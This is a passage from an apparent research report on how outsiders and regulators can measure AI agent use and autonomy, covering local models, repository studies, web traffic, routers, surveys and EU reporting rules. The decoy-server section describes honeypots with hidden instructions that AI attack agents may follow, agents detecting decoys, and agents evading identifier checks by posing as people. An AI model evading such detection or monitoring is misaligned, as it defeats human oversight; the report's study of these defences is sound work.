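| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | A powerful Mac or one high-end gaming GPU | Programmers and enthusiasts |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 billion | A gaming GPU with 8 GB of memory, or a Mac with 16 GB | Owners of many ordinary computers |

The smaller models have recently become good enough for some agent work. Couch (2026), in *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, gave models a small coding test that required them to use tools. Three models that he could run on his laptop four months earlier all scored 0%. By April 2026, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, in versions with 26 and 35 billion parameters, scored 90%, while three closed models scored between 80% and 100%. The test is too small and too easy to rank good models, but the change from 0% to 90% suggests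 that agents on personal computers went from nearly useless to practical for simple coding within a few months.

Speed is no longer a serious obstacle either. In *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, Raschka gets about 40 tokens per second from models with around 30 billion parameters on a Mac or a small Nvidia desktop, and considers this similar in speed to GPT-5.5 on a Pro subscription.

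The growing prompt is a tighter limit because it also takes up memory. Kilo's *The Best Local Coding Models for Any Setup* (2026) estimates that Qwen 3.5 9B can handle about 32,000 tokens on an 8 GB card and about 128,000 on a 12 GB card. The last request of the tax repair alone would reach the smaller card's limit. Kilo, which makes a coding scaffold, recommends models of this size for completing lines and writing single functions, but not for long sessions.

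### Scans for exposed servers

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. A user can change one setting to make it accept them from the whole internet, and anyone who scans the internet can then find it. Such scans are the main way outsiders have counted local models directly.

SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, carried out the largest such count with Censys, which maps devices on the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations over 293 days, covering 175,108 different Ollama servers in 130 countries. A little over 30% of the servers were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

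Most of those servers were not there for long. SentinelLABS saw 36% of them only once. The 13% it saw more than 100 times, about 23,000 servers, appeared about 240 times each on average and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. If SentinelLABS checked roughly once a day, which would fit these figures, a typical day's scan would have found around 25,000 servers rather than all 175,000.

An earlier Cisco study, from 2025, found far fewer exposed Ollama servers, just over 1,100, according to TechInformed. It used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The difference between the two counts does not show that the number of exposed servers grew. SentinelLABS added new servers to its total for most of a year, so it would have counted more than a brief search did even if the true number had stayed the same.

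Just over 48% of the servers in the SentinelLABS study advertised tool calling, which would be about 84,000 servers. SentinelLABS takes this as evidence that people are building models into larger systems that act, but the figure is better read as the share of servers that could have supported an agent. Ollama reports which functions the installed model supports, and a model that supports tools may be used only to answer questions. The scaffold would show whether an agent exists, but it may run on another computer, and the scan doesn't record it.

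Even that may be an overestimate for demanding work. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. These are older and mostly smaller than the models that passed Couch's test in April 2026. The scan ended before local coding agents became practical for many people, so it can't show how many have started using them since.

Exposed servers are also an unrepresentative sample. Careful companies keep their servers behind firewalls, and most laptop users keep Ollama's default setting, so neither group appears in the count. Companies that run larger models are likely to use vLLM or a similar program, which a search for Ollama does not find. The exposed servers probably belong disproportionately to hobbyists and to people who exposed them by mistake.

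SentinelLABS also could not always tell who owned the servers. It classified 56% of them as belonging to fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When it grouped the same data another way, 32% were on telecom and residential networks and another 32% were with the largest cloud companies. It left 16% to 19% unclassified, depending on the method.

A smaller group of about 5,000 servers is more informative. These servers had strong capabilities, an average uptime of 87%, and an average of 1.8 models running, so somebody evidently relies on them. But uptime only measures whether a server is available, and an idle server can have the same uptime as one that runs an agent all night.

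### Downloads and surveys

Developers publish most open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website that shows a download count for each one. The count rises when a computer fetches the model's files, whether or not anyone then runs the model as an agent.

Download counts don't reliably show how many agents run on an open-weight model. A student may download a model, find that it doesn't fit in her laptop's memory and delete it, which adds one download and no agents. A bank may also download the model once, but copy it to 20 servers and use it for 3,000 employees' agents. If each server instead downloaded a new copy every time it restarted, and restarted daily, the bank would add about 600 downloads a month. Saving a copy would then reduce its downloads to almost none without changing its use of agents.

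The counts are also scattered across copies of the same model. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the model files on the servers it studied used four-bit formats. Such files are often compressed versions of a larger original, and other people may publish them under their own names. Ollama normally fetches models from its own library. A researcher would have to find and combine the counts for all these copies, and would still miss any copy passed directly from one user to another.

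Download counts may be more useful for the largest models. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, and few people download that much out of curiosity, so a download of it is better evidence of serious intent than a download of a model that fits on a phone. The download still doesn't show whether the user built an agent, or whether the user was a commercial host with thousands of customers.

Surveys can reach users who don't show up in scans or download counts, but the usual questions are too broad. A bank that bought Ergo through Bedrock and a bank that ran it on its own hardware would both say they used open-weight models. Gerganov would count as an almost daily user of a local agent, although he gives it only small tasks. A company's head of technology might also not know that some of the company's programmers run models on their laptops.

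A better survey would ask whose computers ran the model, how long the latest session lasted before a person looked at the work, and which actions the agent could take without approval. People remember such details badly, so the survey would work best if some respondents agreed to export them from their scaffolds. Motives are easier to learn about than these details. Amazon (2026) says customers want open weights to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data, but it doesn't say how many do either.

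### How far open models are behind closed ones

Outsiders can measure very little local use directly, and the models' abilities are at most indirect evidence of it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average.

For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open model, and counted the time between the two dates as the gap for that day. To test significance, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the scores. It treated an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

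This test is lenient, because an open model can pass it while probably being weaker than the closed one. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months. Epoch AI also gives two reasons its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

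Other estimates are consistent with this. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

The evidence on long tasks is the most relevant to autonomy. AISI compared GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it was almost seven months behind. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also can't tell whether the model stopped because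 it lacked cybersecurity skill or because it lacked long-term planning.

The larger Kimi K3 did better on the same attack but fell well short of the best closed models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models did so in six and seven.

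By October, the leading open model had almost caught up with closed models on at least one general measure. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Anthropic released the stronger Fable 5.2 less than three weeks later.

### Do closed models show new autonomy first?

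If closed models are months ahead of open ones, their developers may see new kinds of autonomy before local users can achieve them. For example, an agent that can run a software project alone for two days would appear in Anthropic's or OpenAI's logs before open models reached the same level. On this view, the missing records of local use matter less, because the developers' logs already preview what local agents will do.

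Amazon's results, published with Ergo on December 1, offer some support. The table below shows the best scores among the models Amazon compared, along with the scores of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April.

| Test | Best open model | Best closed model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 73.3 | 76.4 | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 63.3 | 65.2 | 13.1 |
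| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 31.5 | 69.9 | 9.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own test) | 20.5 | 72.6 | 7.3 |

Open and closed models score about the same on the first three tests. On Ultra Long Horizon, the best closed model, Fable 5.2, scores more than three times as high as the best open model, Ergo. Amazon designed that test itself, but any resulting bias would probably favour Ergo, so it is unlikely to explain the closed models' lead. The most capable agents for the longest tasks therefore seem to run on closed models.

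The preview may be short, though, because the best open model in December scored higher on all five tests than GPT-5.5, which was only seven months old. The large gap in scores on Ultra Long Horizon reflects how quickly closed models improved after April, and open models could make up much of it just as quickly.

A more basic objection is that capability sets only a maximum for autonomy. Suppose one shop uses Fable 5.2 to rebuild its website and has a programmer approve every change. Another shop runs a much weaker model on its own server and lets it sort 400 customer complaints overnight and issue refunds without anyone's approval. The second agent has more autonomy because its owner allows it, which required no new model. No developer has any record of that agent.

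Open models can already do many useful tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth. For these tasks, the four-month or seven-month gap has little effect on who first stops supervising an agent.

Scaffolds can matter as much as models. GMI Cloud notes that changing the scaffold can move a model's coding score by 10 to 26 points. On Amazon's run of DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral's Large 4 differed by 19 points. A scaffold can also make an agent more autonomous without improving any score, for instance by waking it every hour to read an inbox. People who run open-source scaffolds at home can add such a feature immediately, without waiting for a developer to decide it is safe enough for millions of customers.

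Low running costs could encourage local users to leave agents unattended for longer. AISI's simulated attack used up to 100 million tokens per run. At the developers' own prices for model access, that cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. For someone who already owns the hardware, running an agent for another night costs little more than the electricity. At that price, an agent that repeatedly tries and fails may be worth running, even if nobody would pay a closed developer for the same attempts.

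The objection has limits too, because people can connect the same open-source scaffold to open-weight or closed models. A new habit among local users will therefore often spread to customers of closed models. Anthropic might then notice it in the tool calls on its API, though possibly only after it had become common.

The case for treating a developer's logs as an early view of local agent use is strongest for long and difficult projects, which only the newest closed models can finish. An increase in such projects in the logs is a reasonable warning that local agents could attempt them within about half a year. The case is much weaker for routine work, where autonomy depends mainly on what the owner allows. For example, a rise in automatic approvals among Claude Code users gives little indication of how a hobbyist with a gaming PC will set up an agent.

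Researchers can compare the abilities of open-weight models with those of earlier leading models, but they lack the data to compare how people use them. METR measured the length of software task that an agent can complete half the time, and found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 performed about as well as the best models from late 2024. To make the same comparison for use, a researcher would need to know when users of local models began leaving their agents to work overnight, and neither an Ollama scan nor a download count shows that date.

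## What can be measured without the developer

Agents also leave traces where they act. If the programmer publishes her tax repair on GitHub, anyone can examine the change, whether the model ran at Anthropic, on Bedrock or on her own laptop. Websites record agents' visits, routers record the requests they pass on, and researchers can survey people about what their agents do. These sources are much better evidence of how many people or projects use agents than of how much autonomy the agents have.

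### How a repository study recognises an agent

A repository holds a project's code and the history of its commits (saved changes). Programmers often group commits in a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to accept them. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 public GitHub projects for signs of 63 coding agents in February 2026. Each project had been active recently and had at least 10 stars (bookmarks from other users), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits.

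| Trace | Example | How a user can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| File | CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Claude Code | Keep the file out of the repository |
| Signature in a commit | A line naming Claude as co-author | Change a setting in Claude Code |
| Branch name | A working copy of the code whose name begins with "copilot/" | Choose another name |
| Label on a pull request | "codex" | Delete the label |

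Suppose the shop's code is public and the programmer makes the tax repair with Claude Code. Claude Code writes the commit and adds a line naming Claude as co-author. The study downloads the project's history, finds the line, labels the commit as AI-assisted and counts the shop's project as an adopter.

If she switches the signature off, the study labels the same commit as human. The study can still count the project as using agents if the repository contains a CLAUDE.md file. If she keeps that file on her laptop, the project's list of ignored files may still include it. Without any of these traces, the study counts the project as not using agents, even though the agent did the same work.

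The method produces few false positives. Two of the researchers checked about 400 flagged commits and found that only 2% were clear errors. The agents it misses create far more uncertainty, as the estimate of total adoption shows.

| Group of projects | Number | Share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent files, or a mention of them in the list of files to leave out | 15,467 | 12.1% |
| No such files, but recognised agent commits | 12,951 | 10.1% |
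| Both groups together (low estimate) | 28,418 | 22.2% |
| With an allowance for hidden users (high estimate) | About 36,687 | 28.7% |

To calculate the allowance, Robbes and colleagues looked at the 15,467 projects with evidence of agent files and found that only 61% also had recognised agent commits. If projects that use agents without such files have recognised commits at the same rate, the 12,951 projects with recognised commits but no files are 61% of the true number, which would be about 21,220. Adding the 15,467 projects with files gives the high estimate.

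The result depends heavily on the 61%. Total adoption would be 37% if only 40% of agent users without files left recognised commits, and 25% if 80% did. People who keep agent files out of sight may also be more likely to switch off signatures, which would make adoption higher than estimated. But some projects with agent files may have tried an agent and given it up, which would make it lower. Robbes and colleagues examined 500 projects whose share of AI-assisted commits had dropped to zero, and half of them had since added or changed an agent file, so many of the apparent dropouts were probably still using agents.

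A change in default settings can also look like a change in adoption. Suppose 1,000 projects use agents all year, but an update cuts the share that leave signatures from 70% to 50%. A study that relied on signatures would report a drop from 700 projects to 500. A new default can instead make agent use look higher than it is. In 2026, Microsoft's code editor VS Code began naming Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as co-author of users' commits. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that the co-author line appeared even on commits written entirely without Copilot, until Microsoft reversed the change.

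### Recognising agents without signatures

Researchers have tried to identify unsigned agent commits from their content. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the signatures and trained programs to tell agents' commits from people's. Most of the useful evidence came from the commit message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a typical human one.

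Those differences are too small to label individual commits reliably. Agents made about 5,900 of every 100,000 commits in the test. The best program would flag about 8,800 commits, but only about 2,900 of those would be agent commits, and it would miss the other 3,000 agent commits. Its real accuracy may be somewhat better, because some of the "human" commits it flagged could be unsigned agent work. But it barely beat chance on Claude Code when its training data contained no Claude Code commits, so it would be a poor way to find new agents.

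### Commits and pull requests lead to different answers

Even a complete count of signatures would misrepresent agent use, because agents deliver their work in different ways. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and compared the resulting commit counts with AIDev, a separate collection of agents' pull requests.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found by Khosravani and Mockus |
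|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |

Codex usually works in the cloud and submits a pull request. When a maintainer accepts it, GitHub can combine its commits into one, which removes the agent's name from the history. Claude Code more often commits directly. Counting only commits would therefore make it look as if hardly anyone used Codex, and counting only pull requests would do the same for Claude Code.

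The kind of work also differs by route. Devin, a coding agent that uses both routes, mostly added features in its pull requests and mostly fixed bugs in its direct commits. If its users moved from one route to the other, a study of only one route would suggest that they had changed what they used Devin for.

Recent growth is too large for these problems to explain entirely. Khosravani and Mockus found that, in projects with at least one recognised agent commit, agents' share of commits, excluding ordinary bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which covers GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report (2026), the share of pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, an independent tracker, found signs of agents in 32.5%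 of a sample of public pull requests up to late September. It relies on declared signatures for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, which may explain part of the difference from GitHub's figure.

### What public code shows about autonomy

None of these figures measures how closely people supervise the agents. Robbes and colleagues point out that a signed commit may come from a developer who trusted the agent completely, or from one who read and edited every line. The timing of pull requests is ambiguous too. According to Amplifying, pull requests from Copilot's agent fall by 22% at weekends, while those from Claude Code rise by 1%. Claude Code might be working unattended at weekends, or it might have more hobbyist users.

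Session logs that software developers choose to publish are much better evidence. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that saves a session's prompts and tool calls and links them to the resulting commits. It also records whether the agent or the person wrote each line.

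The results broadly agree with Anthropic's. The 229,000 user prompts led to about 2 million tool calls, or roughly nine per prompt, while Anthropic found about ten actions per prompt in Claude Code. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted almost an hour, somewhat longer than in Anthropic's January data, and users interrupted 4.5% of turns. This confirmation from outside Anthropic is useful, but about 69% of the data came from Claude Code, so it mostly confirms the figures for one product.

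Baumann and colleagues also measured "vibe coding", which they define as sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. It grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% about half a year later. But the share of code an agent writes is a weak measure of its autonomy, because an agent can write all the code under close supervision. Even in vibe coding sessions, the most common type of user, at 37%, was an "expert nitpicker" who meticulously corrected the agent's work.

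People who publish their sessions are early adopters, and they may supervise agents differently when they know strangers can read the log. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covered a somewhat wider group by adding sessions that developers had saved with another tool, SpecStory, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. But these developers had also made their logs public.

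### Website traffic and signed agents

Agents that browse the web leave records with the websites they visit and the companies that carry the traffic. The best-known figures come from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites. Its *2025 Year in Review* separates bots that collect training data or build search indexes from "user action" bots, which open pages as part of a task a user has given them. Cloudflare reports that user-action traffic grew more than fifteenfold in 2025.

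This category comes closest to agents, but it started small. All AI bots other than Google's main crawler together made only 4.2% of requests for web pages that year. According to PPC Land, people made 43.5% and bots unrelated to AI made 47.9%.

Broader claims about "agent traffic" are less useful because they can include requests from ordinary bots and from crawlers collecting training data. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* says that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and presents this as a milestone for agents. But people already made fewer than half of page requests in 2025, mainly because of ordinary bots. In June 2026, 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were for AI training.

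A visit also contains little information about how closely a person is supervising the AI. A chatbot that opens one page while its user waits and an agent that compares 200 suppliers overnight both count as user action. An agent that controls the user's browser may not count at all, because its requests can look like the user's.

Cryptographic signatures could make agents easier for websites to recognise. The company that operates an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the public key to check who sent it. Another program can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature.

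In April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) began publishing statistics on the adoption of AI agent standards. If it became common for operators to sign their agents' requests, an online shop could reliably count visits from each operator's agents. The shop still wouldn't know which model an agent used or whether a person had approved a purchase, unless the operator added that information. A missing signature also wouldn't mean that the visitor was human, since anyone who runs an agent at home can leave its requests unsigned.

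### Decoy servers

Security researchers can also detect attacks by AI agents using a honeypot, a decoy server that looks vulnerable and records everything its visitors do. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up honeypots with hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. They also analysed how quickly the attacker responded. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents, or about one agent per million attempts.

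That figure is now two years old, and the method has become less reliable as developers train models to resist hidden instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) instead built decoys that make an agent reveal itself as it pursues its task. For example, a decoy may release a password only after the visitor writes an explanation of a planned change. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include, so the explanation helps to identify the model.

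Other tests identify the scaffold. Some scaffolds hide passwords from the model by replacing them with a mask. If the decoy supplies a fake password and the agent then tries to log in with the masked version, the scaffold must have replaced it. The decoy can also delay a reply to measure how long the scaffold waits before timing out. In laboratory tests, Pasquini and colleagues identified the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time and the right scaffold from four candidates 92% of the time.

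These decoys are one of the few sources that can recognise an agent even if its owner runs an open-weight model at home and wants to stay hidden. But Pasquini and colleagues tested agents that they ran themselves, so they didn't measure how many agents attack real servers. Counts from deployed decoys will also miss careful attackers. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that recognised 97% of open-source decoys when its instructions included clues to look for, and 19% when they didn't.

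A decoy gives only indirect evidence of autonomy. It can record that a visitor issued forty commands in ten minutes, which suggests that nobody considered each one carefully. It can't show whether a person chose the target, watched the attack or decided when to stop. Attackers are also an unusual group, so a trend among them would be weak evidence about agents in banks or shops.

### What routers can count

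Routers can compare many developers' models in a way that no single developer can. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied metadata covering more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. They had no access to the text of prompts or answers, so they relied on topic labels that OpenRouter's software had assigned to about 0.25% of requests to find out what people used the models for.

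Open-weight models accounted for about a third of tokens by late 2025, and newer data suggest a higher share. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper with OpenRouter data up to April 2026, finds that only about 15% of customer spending went to open-weight models. It also reports that their share of tokens overstates their economic weight roughly threefold, which implies a token share of around 45%.

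Much of this use does not involve agents. In the study by Aubakirova and colleagues, more than half of open-weight tokens went to role-play, such as interactive stories, and only 15% to 20% to programming. A rise in the open-weight share could therefore mean more role-play rather than more agents that developers cannot see.

Tool use is a better sign of agents. Each model response comes with a code for why the model stopped, and one of these codes means it stopped to call a tool. Aubakirova and colleagues found that requests ending with this code accounted for a growing share of tokens. The finance paper uses the same code to define agentic use.

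Under this definition, 87% of the tax repair's input tokens would count as agentic. Its first eleven requests, which contained 220,000 of the 252,000 input tokens, ended in tool calls, and the twelfth ended in a message to the programmer. The figure would be the same if the programmer approved every command. As with any token count, a long repair would also count for far more than a short one.

OpenRouter's data can show how often an application uses several models, which individual developers can't find out. In the latest month of the finance paper's data, 35.8% of applications used two or more models, and the typical application sent all its tokens to one. Products that split a task among three developers, like the one in the earlier example, seem to be a minority, at least on OpenRouter.

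The choice of platform limits all these results. Small open-weight models lost share on OpenRouter during 2025, but Aubakirova and colleagues warn that total use of these models may have grown, because they are the ones people most often run on their own machines. Customers who stay with a router may also be unusual, since a large bank, for example, can buy directly from a developer or a cloud company.

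### Asking the people who run agents

Surveys can cover agents that leave no public trace. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, including 86 with agents in use, and interviewed 20 teams in depth. The questions covered models, system design, evaluation and operating constraints. Its main finding is that teams make agents reliable through the design of the whole system rather than advances in algorithms. This supports the view that an agent's autonomy depends on its deployment.

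The sample is too small to track a trend closely. Even if the 86 practitioners were a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The results of a second survey of the same size would have to differ by about 15 points before anyone could be reasonably confident that practice had changed. People who agree to take part may also be prouder of their agents than those who refuse.

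Official business surveys have much larger and more representative samples, but their questions are usually too general to show how companies use agents or whether people review the agents' work. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, for instance, asks companies whether they use AI. A bank whose staff ask a chatbot to shorten emails would answer yes, and so would a bank whose agents approve refunds, whether or not anyone reviews those decisions.

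### Which blind spots outsiders can reach

An agent's signature on a public commit stays visible even if the customer has a zero-retention contract or buys access to the model through Amazon's cloud. Outsiders can therefore find traces of activity that the developer never recorded.

| Source | Blind spots it reaches | Evidence on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Public commits and pull requests | All four, if the work is public and the agent leaves a trace | Very little |
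| Published session logs | All four, if the user volunteers | Turn length, interruptions and corrections |
| Website traffic | All four, if the agent visits a website that can recognise it | Very little |
| Decoy servers | All four, among attackers | Speed and persistence |
| Routers | Third-party scaffolds, and the zero-retention and cloud traffic sent through the router | Tool use, but not supervision |
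| Surveys | All four, if the questions are specific enough | Whatever respondents know and report |

Most of these sources can't show which blind spot an agent was in. If the programmer uses Codex with a local model, her pull request may look the same as one she made with OpenAI's own model. The researcher can tell that an agent did the work but not whether OpenAI has a record of it. So public counts alone can't show what share of agent activity a developer misses.

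All the automatic counts also miss work inside companies' private systems. For example, an agent that sorts a bank's loan applications may never use a public repository or visit an outside website. heise online's *GitHub* reports that about 82% of the source code on GitHub was in private repositories in 2025, and many companies keep code elsewhere. Robbes and colleagues suspect that agent use is higher in industry than in public projects because employers pay for it. Among the public projects of 20 large organisations, evidence of agent files was about 42% more common than average, but those projects may not resemble the organisations' internal work.

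The same is true of the agents that AI developers run in-house. A developer's staff can use models that nobody outside the company can use, on company computers and with private code. The developer could measure this activity better than any of its customers' use, because it controls the model, the scaffold and the workplace. Outsiders know that Anthropic's staff intervened less often in their Claude Code sessions between August and December 2025 only because Anthropic published the figures.

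## Reporting duties and data sharing across developers, clouds and customers

If no company can see enough agent use, several companies could combine what they see. Developers could pool their counts of agent activity, cloud companies could report on the models they resell, and businesses that deploy agents could keep records and send totals to a public body. Current law requires very little of this. Developers' duties mostly concern serious incidents, and the EU has postponed its main logging duty for businesses until December 2027.

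### Who would supply the records

| Form of sharing | What it would add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling among developers | Tasks split between several developers' models | Most approvals, and the models that clouds run |
| Reporting by cloud companies | Use of resold models | Direct sales, and any content the clouds don't store |
| Records kept by deployers | Whole sessions, approvals and outcomes, whichever model the agent uses | Hobbyists, and businesses that keep no logs |

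Better records would have to come from more companies. A handful of developers could agree on a common report in a few meetings, but they don't know who approved the tax repair. The online shop does, and many thousands of other businesses have the same information about their own agents. Somebody would have to persuade or compel each business to count these approvals.

Cloud companies are in between. There are only a few of them, and AWS already handles human review of Fable content on Bedrock, but they usually can't see approvals either.

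### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Much of the thinking about how to collect such records comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assesses three ways to get it.

An agent identifier is a label on an output that shows the recipient an agent produced it. In the tax repair, the scaffold could add one to the deploy command, and the shop's web host would then know that an agent had changed the site. The designer has to decide which outputs carry the label, who can see it, and whether it names a particular agent or only indicates that some agent was involved. The label can also point to an "agent card", which might list the underlying model, the scaffold, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people responsible for it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments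 could use statistics based on identifiers to learn how much agents operate in high-risk settings.

A card listing an agent's permissions would come closer to measuring its autonomy than anything a developer now receives from other companies' agents. But like the agent's code, the card would show only what oversight the owner has set up, not whether anyone carries it out.

Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and can block or pause it. It doesn't require storing the activity, so it is compatible with zero data retention (ZDR). Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs for later study. Logs kept by the company that serves the agent are better for understanding the agent's behaviour as a whole, while logs kept by the companies whose tools it uses are better for understanding its effects on a particular service.

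Chan and colleagues focus on agents that run through a large provider. In 2024 they judged that these agents probably made up a substantial fraction of activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through such providers. That argument is weaker now that open-weight models are only months behind closed ones.

Two substitutes have been proposed for agents outside the large providers. Companies that rent out computing power could look for very large deployments and ask the customer to prove that it keeps logs or uses identifiers. This might catch a company running thousands of agents on rented GPUs, but not a programmer running one on a gaming PC. The services that agents use could also turn away unidentified agents. For example, a bank's payment system could refuse a transfer from an agent without a valid identifier, even if the agent's model ran on a home computer.

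The agent could get around this by using the bank's website as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest proof of human identity for high-risk actions, though agents may learn to forge it. They also worry that the rule would push people towards a few approved providers. To prevent this, they suggest making identifiers easy to get, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt did with free certificates for secure website connections.

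Companies have since built parts of all three measures. For identifiers, Claude Code has session IDs and some web agents sign their requests. Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards monitor activity across requests, and Claude Code can export a log of each approval to the customer. But a Claude Code session ID doesn't carry over when work moves to another developer's model, and a signed web request may not show whether a person approved it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers can design agents to record their own activity in detail, which nobody can do with human workers, but finds that visibility remains limited.

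*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to support standards for agent identifiers and to study agents' behaviour together with the companies that build them. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have mostly regulated models and incidents instead.

### What EU law requires of developers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the detailed rules said they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

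Those rules are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Amazon's and Google's commitments concern the models they develop, so signing doesn't oblige them to report on the Claude models they resell.

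The Code covers ordinary use as well as incidents. After releasing a model, a signatory must gather information about its capabilities, tendencies and effects. Suggested methods include user feedback, searches of public code repositories, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs and metadata. If the signatory also sells products built on the model, it must monitor the model inside them, so Anthropic must monitor its models in Claude Code. The Code mentions model identification for agents only as an example of a safety measure.

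Before release, the signatory sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers. The report must describe how people have used the model and how the signatory expects them to use it. The signatory must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when it is about to release a better model.

A regulator could learn a lot about autonomy from such reports, but the Code doesn't require any particular statistic. One developer could report the median length of its agents' sessions, another could write a paragraph on popular uses, and both might comply. The Code also requires developers to describe how the model fits into other software, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of it, so a developer that can't see a coding company's scaffold has little to describe. The public sees a summary at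 most, and the developer may remove commercially sensitive details from it.

The rules on incidents are much more exact. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm in which the model was involved | Deadline after the developer learns of the involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
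| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Samwald and colleagues recognise that the evidence behind an incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer hears of it. Under the Code, signatories address this by recording relevant information in advance and telling customers and other companies how to report incidents. The reporting channel helps with use the developer cannot see only if somebody uses it. If an agent on Bedrock shut down a hospital's network, Anthropic's two days to report the incident would begin when AWS, the hospital or a newspaper alerted it.

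Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to request information and access to models, and to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission says the office will normally start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions are insufficient. The office could probably ask Anthropic for Claude Code session counts if it needed them to assess a risk, but Anthropic could not provide the content of a Bedrock session it never received, even if fined.

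The EU also amended the Act this summer. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives July 27 as the date the amendments entered into force. Under the amendments, the AI Office supervises AI systems built by the same corporate group as the model they use, with exceptions that include some high-risk systems and financial institutions, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This description covers Claude Code but not a coding agent that another company builds on Claude. The AI Office will therefore probably have the clearest view of the systems that developers can already see best.

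### Logs that businesses must keep

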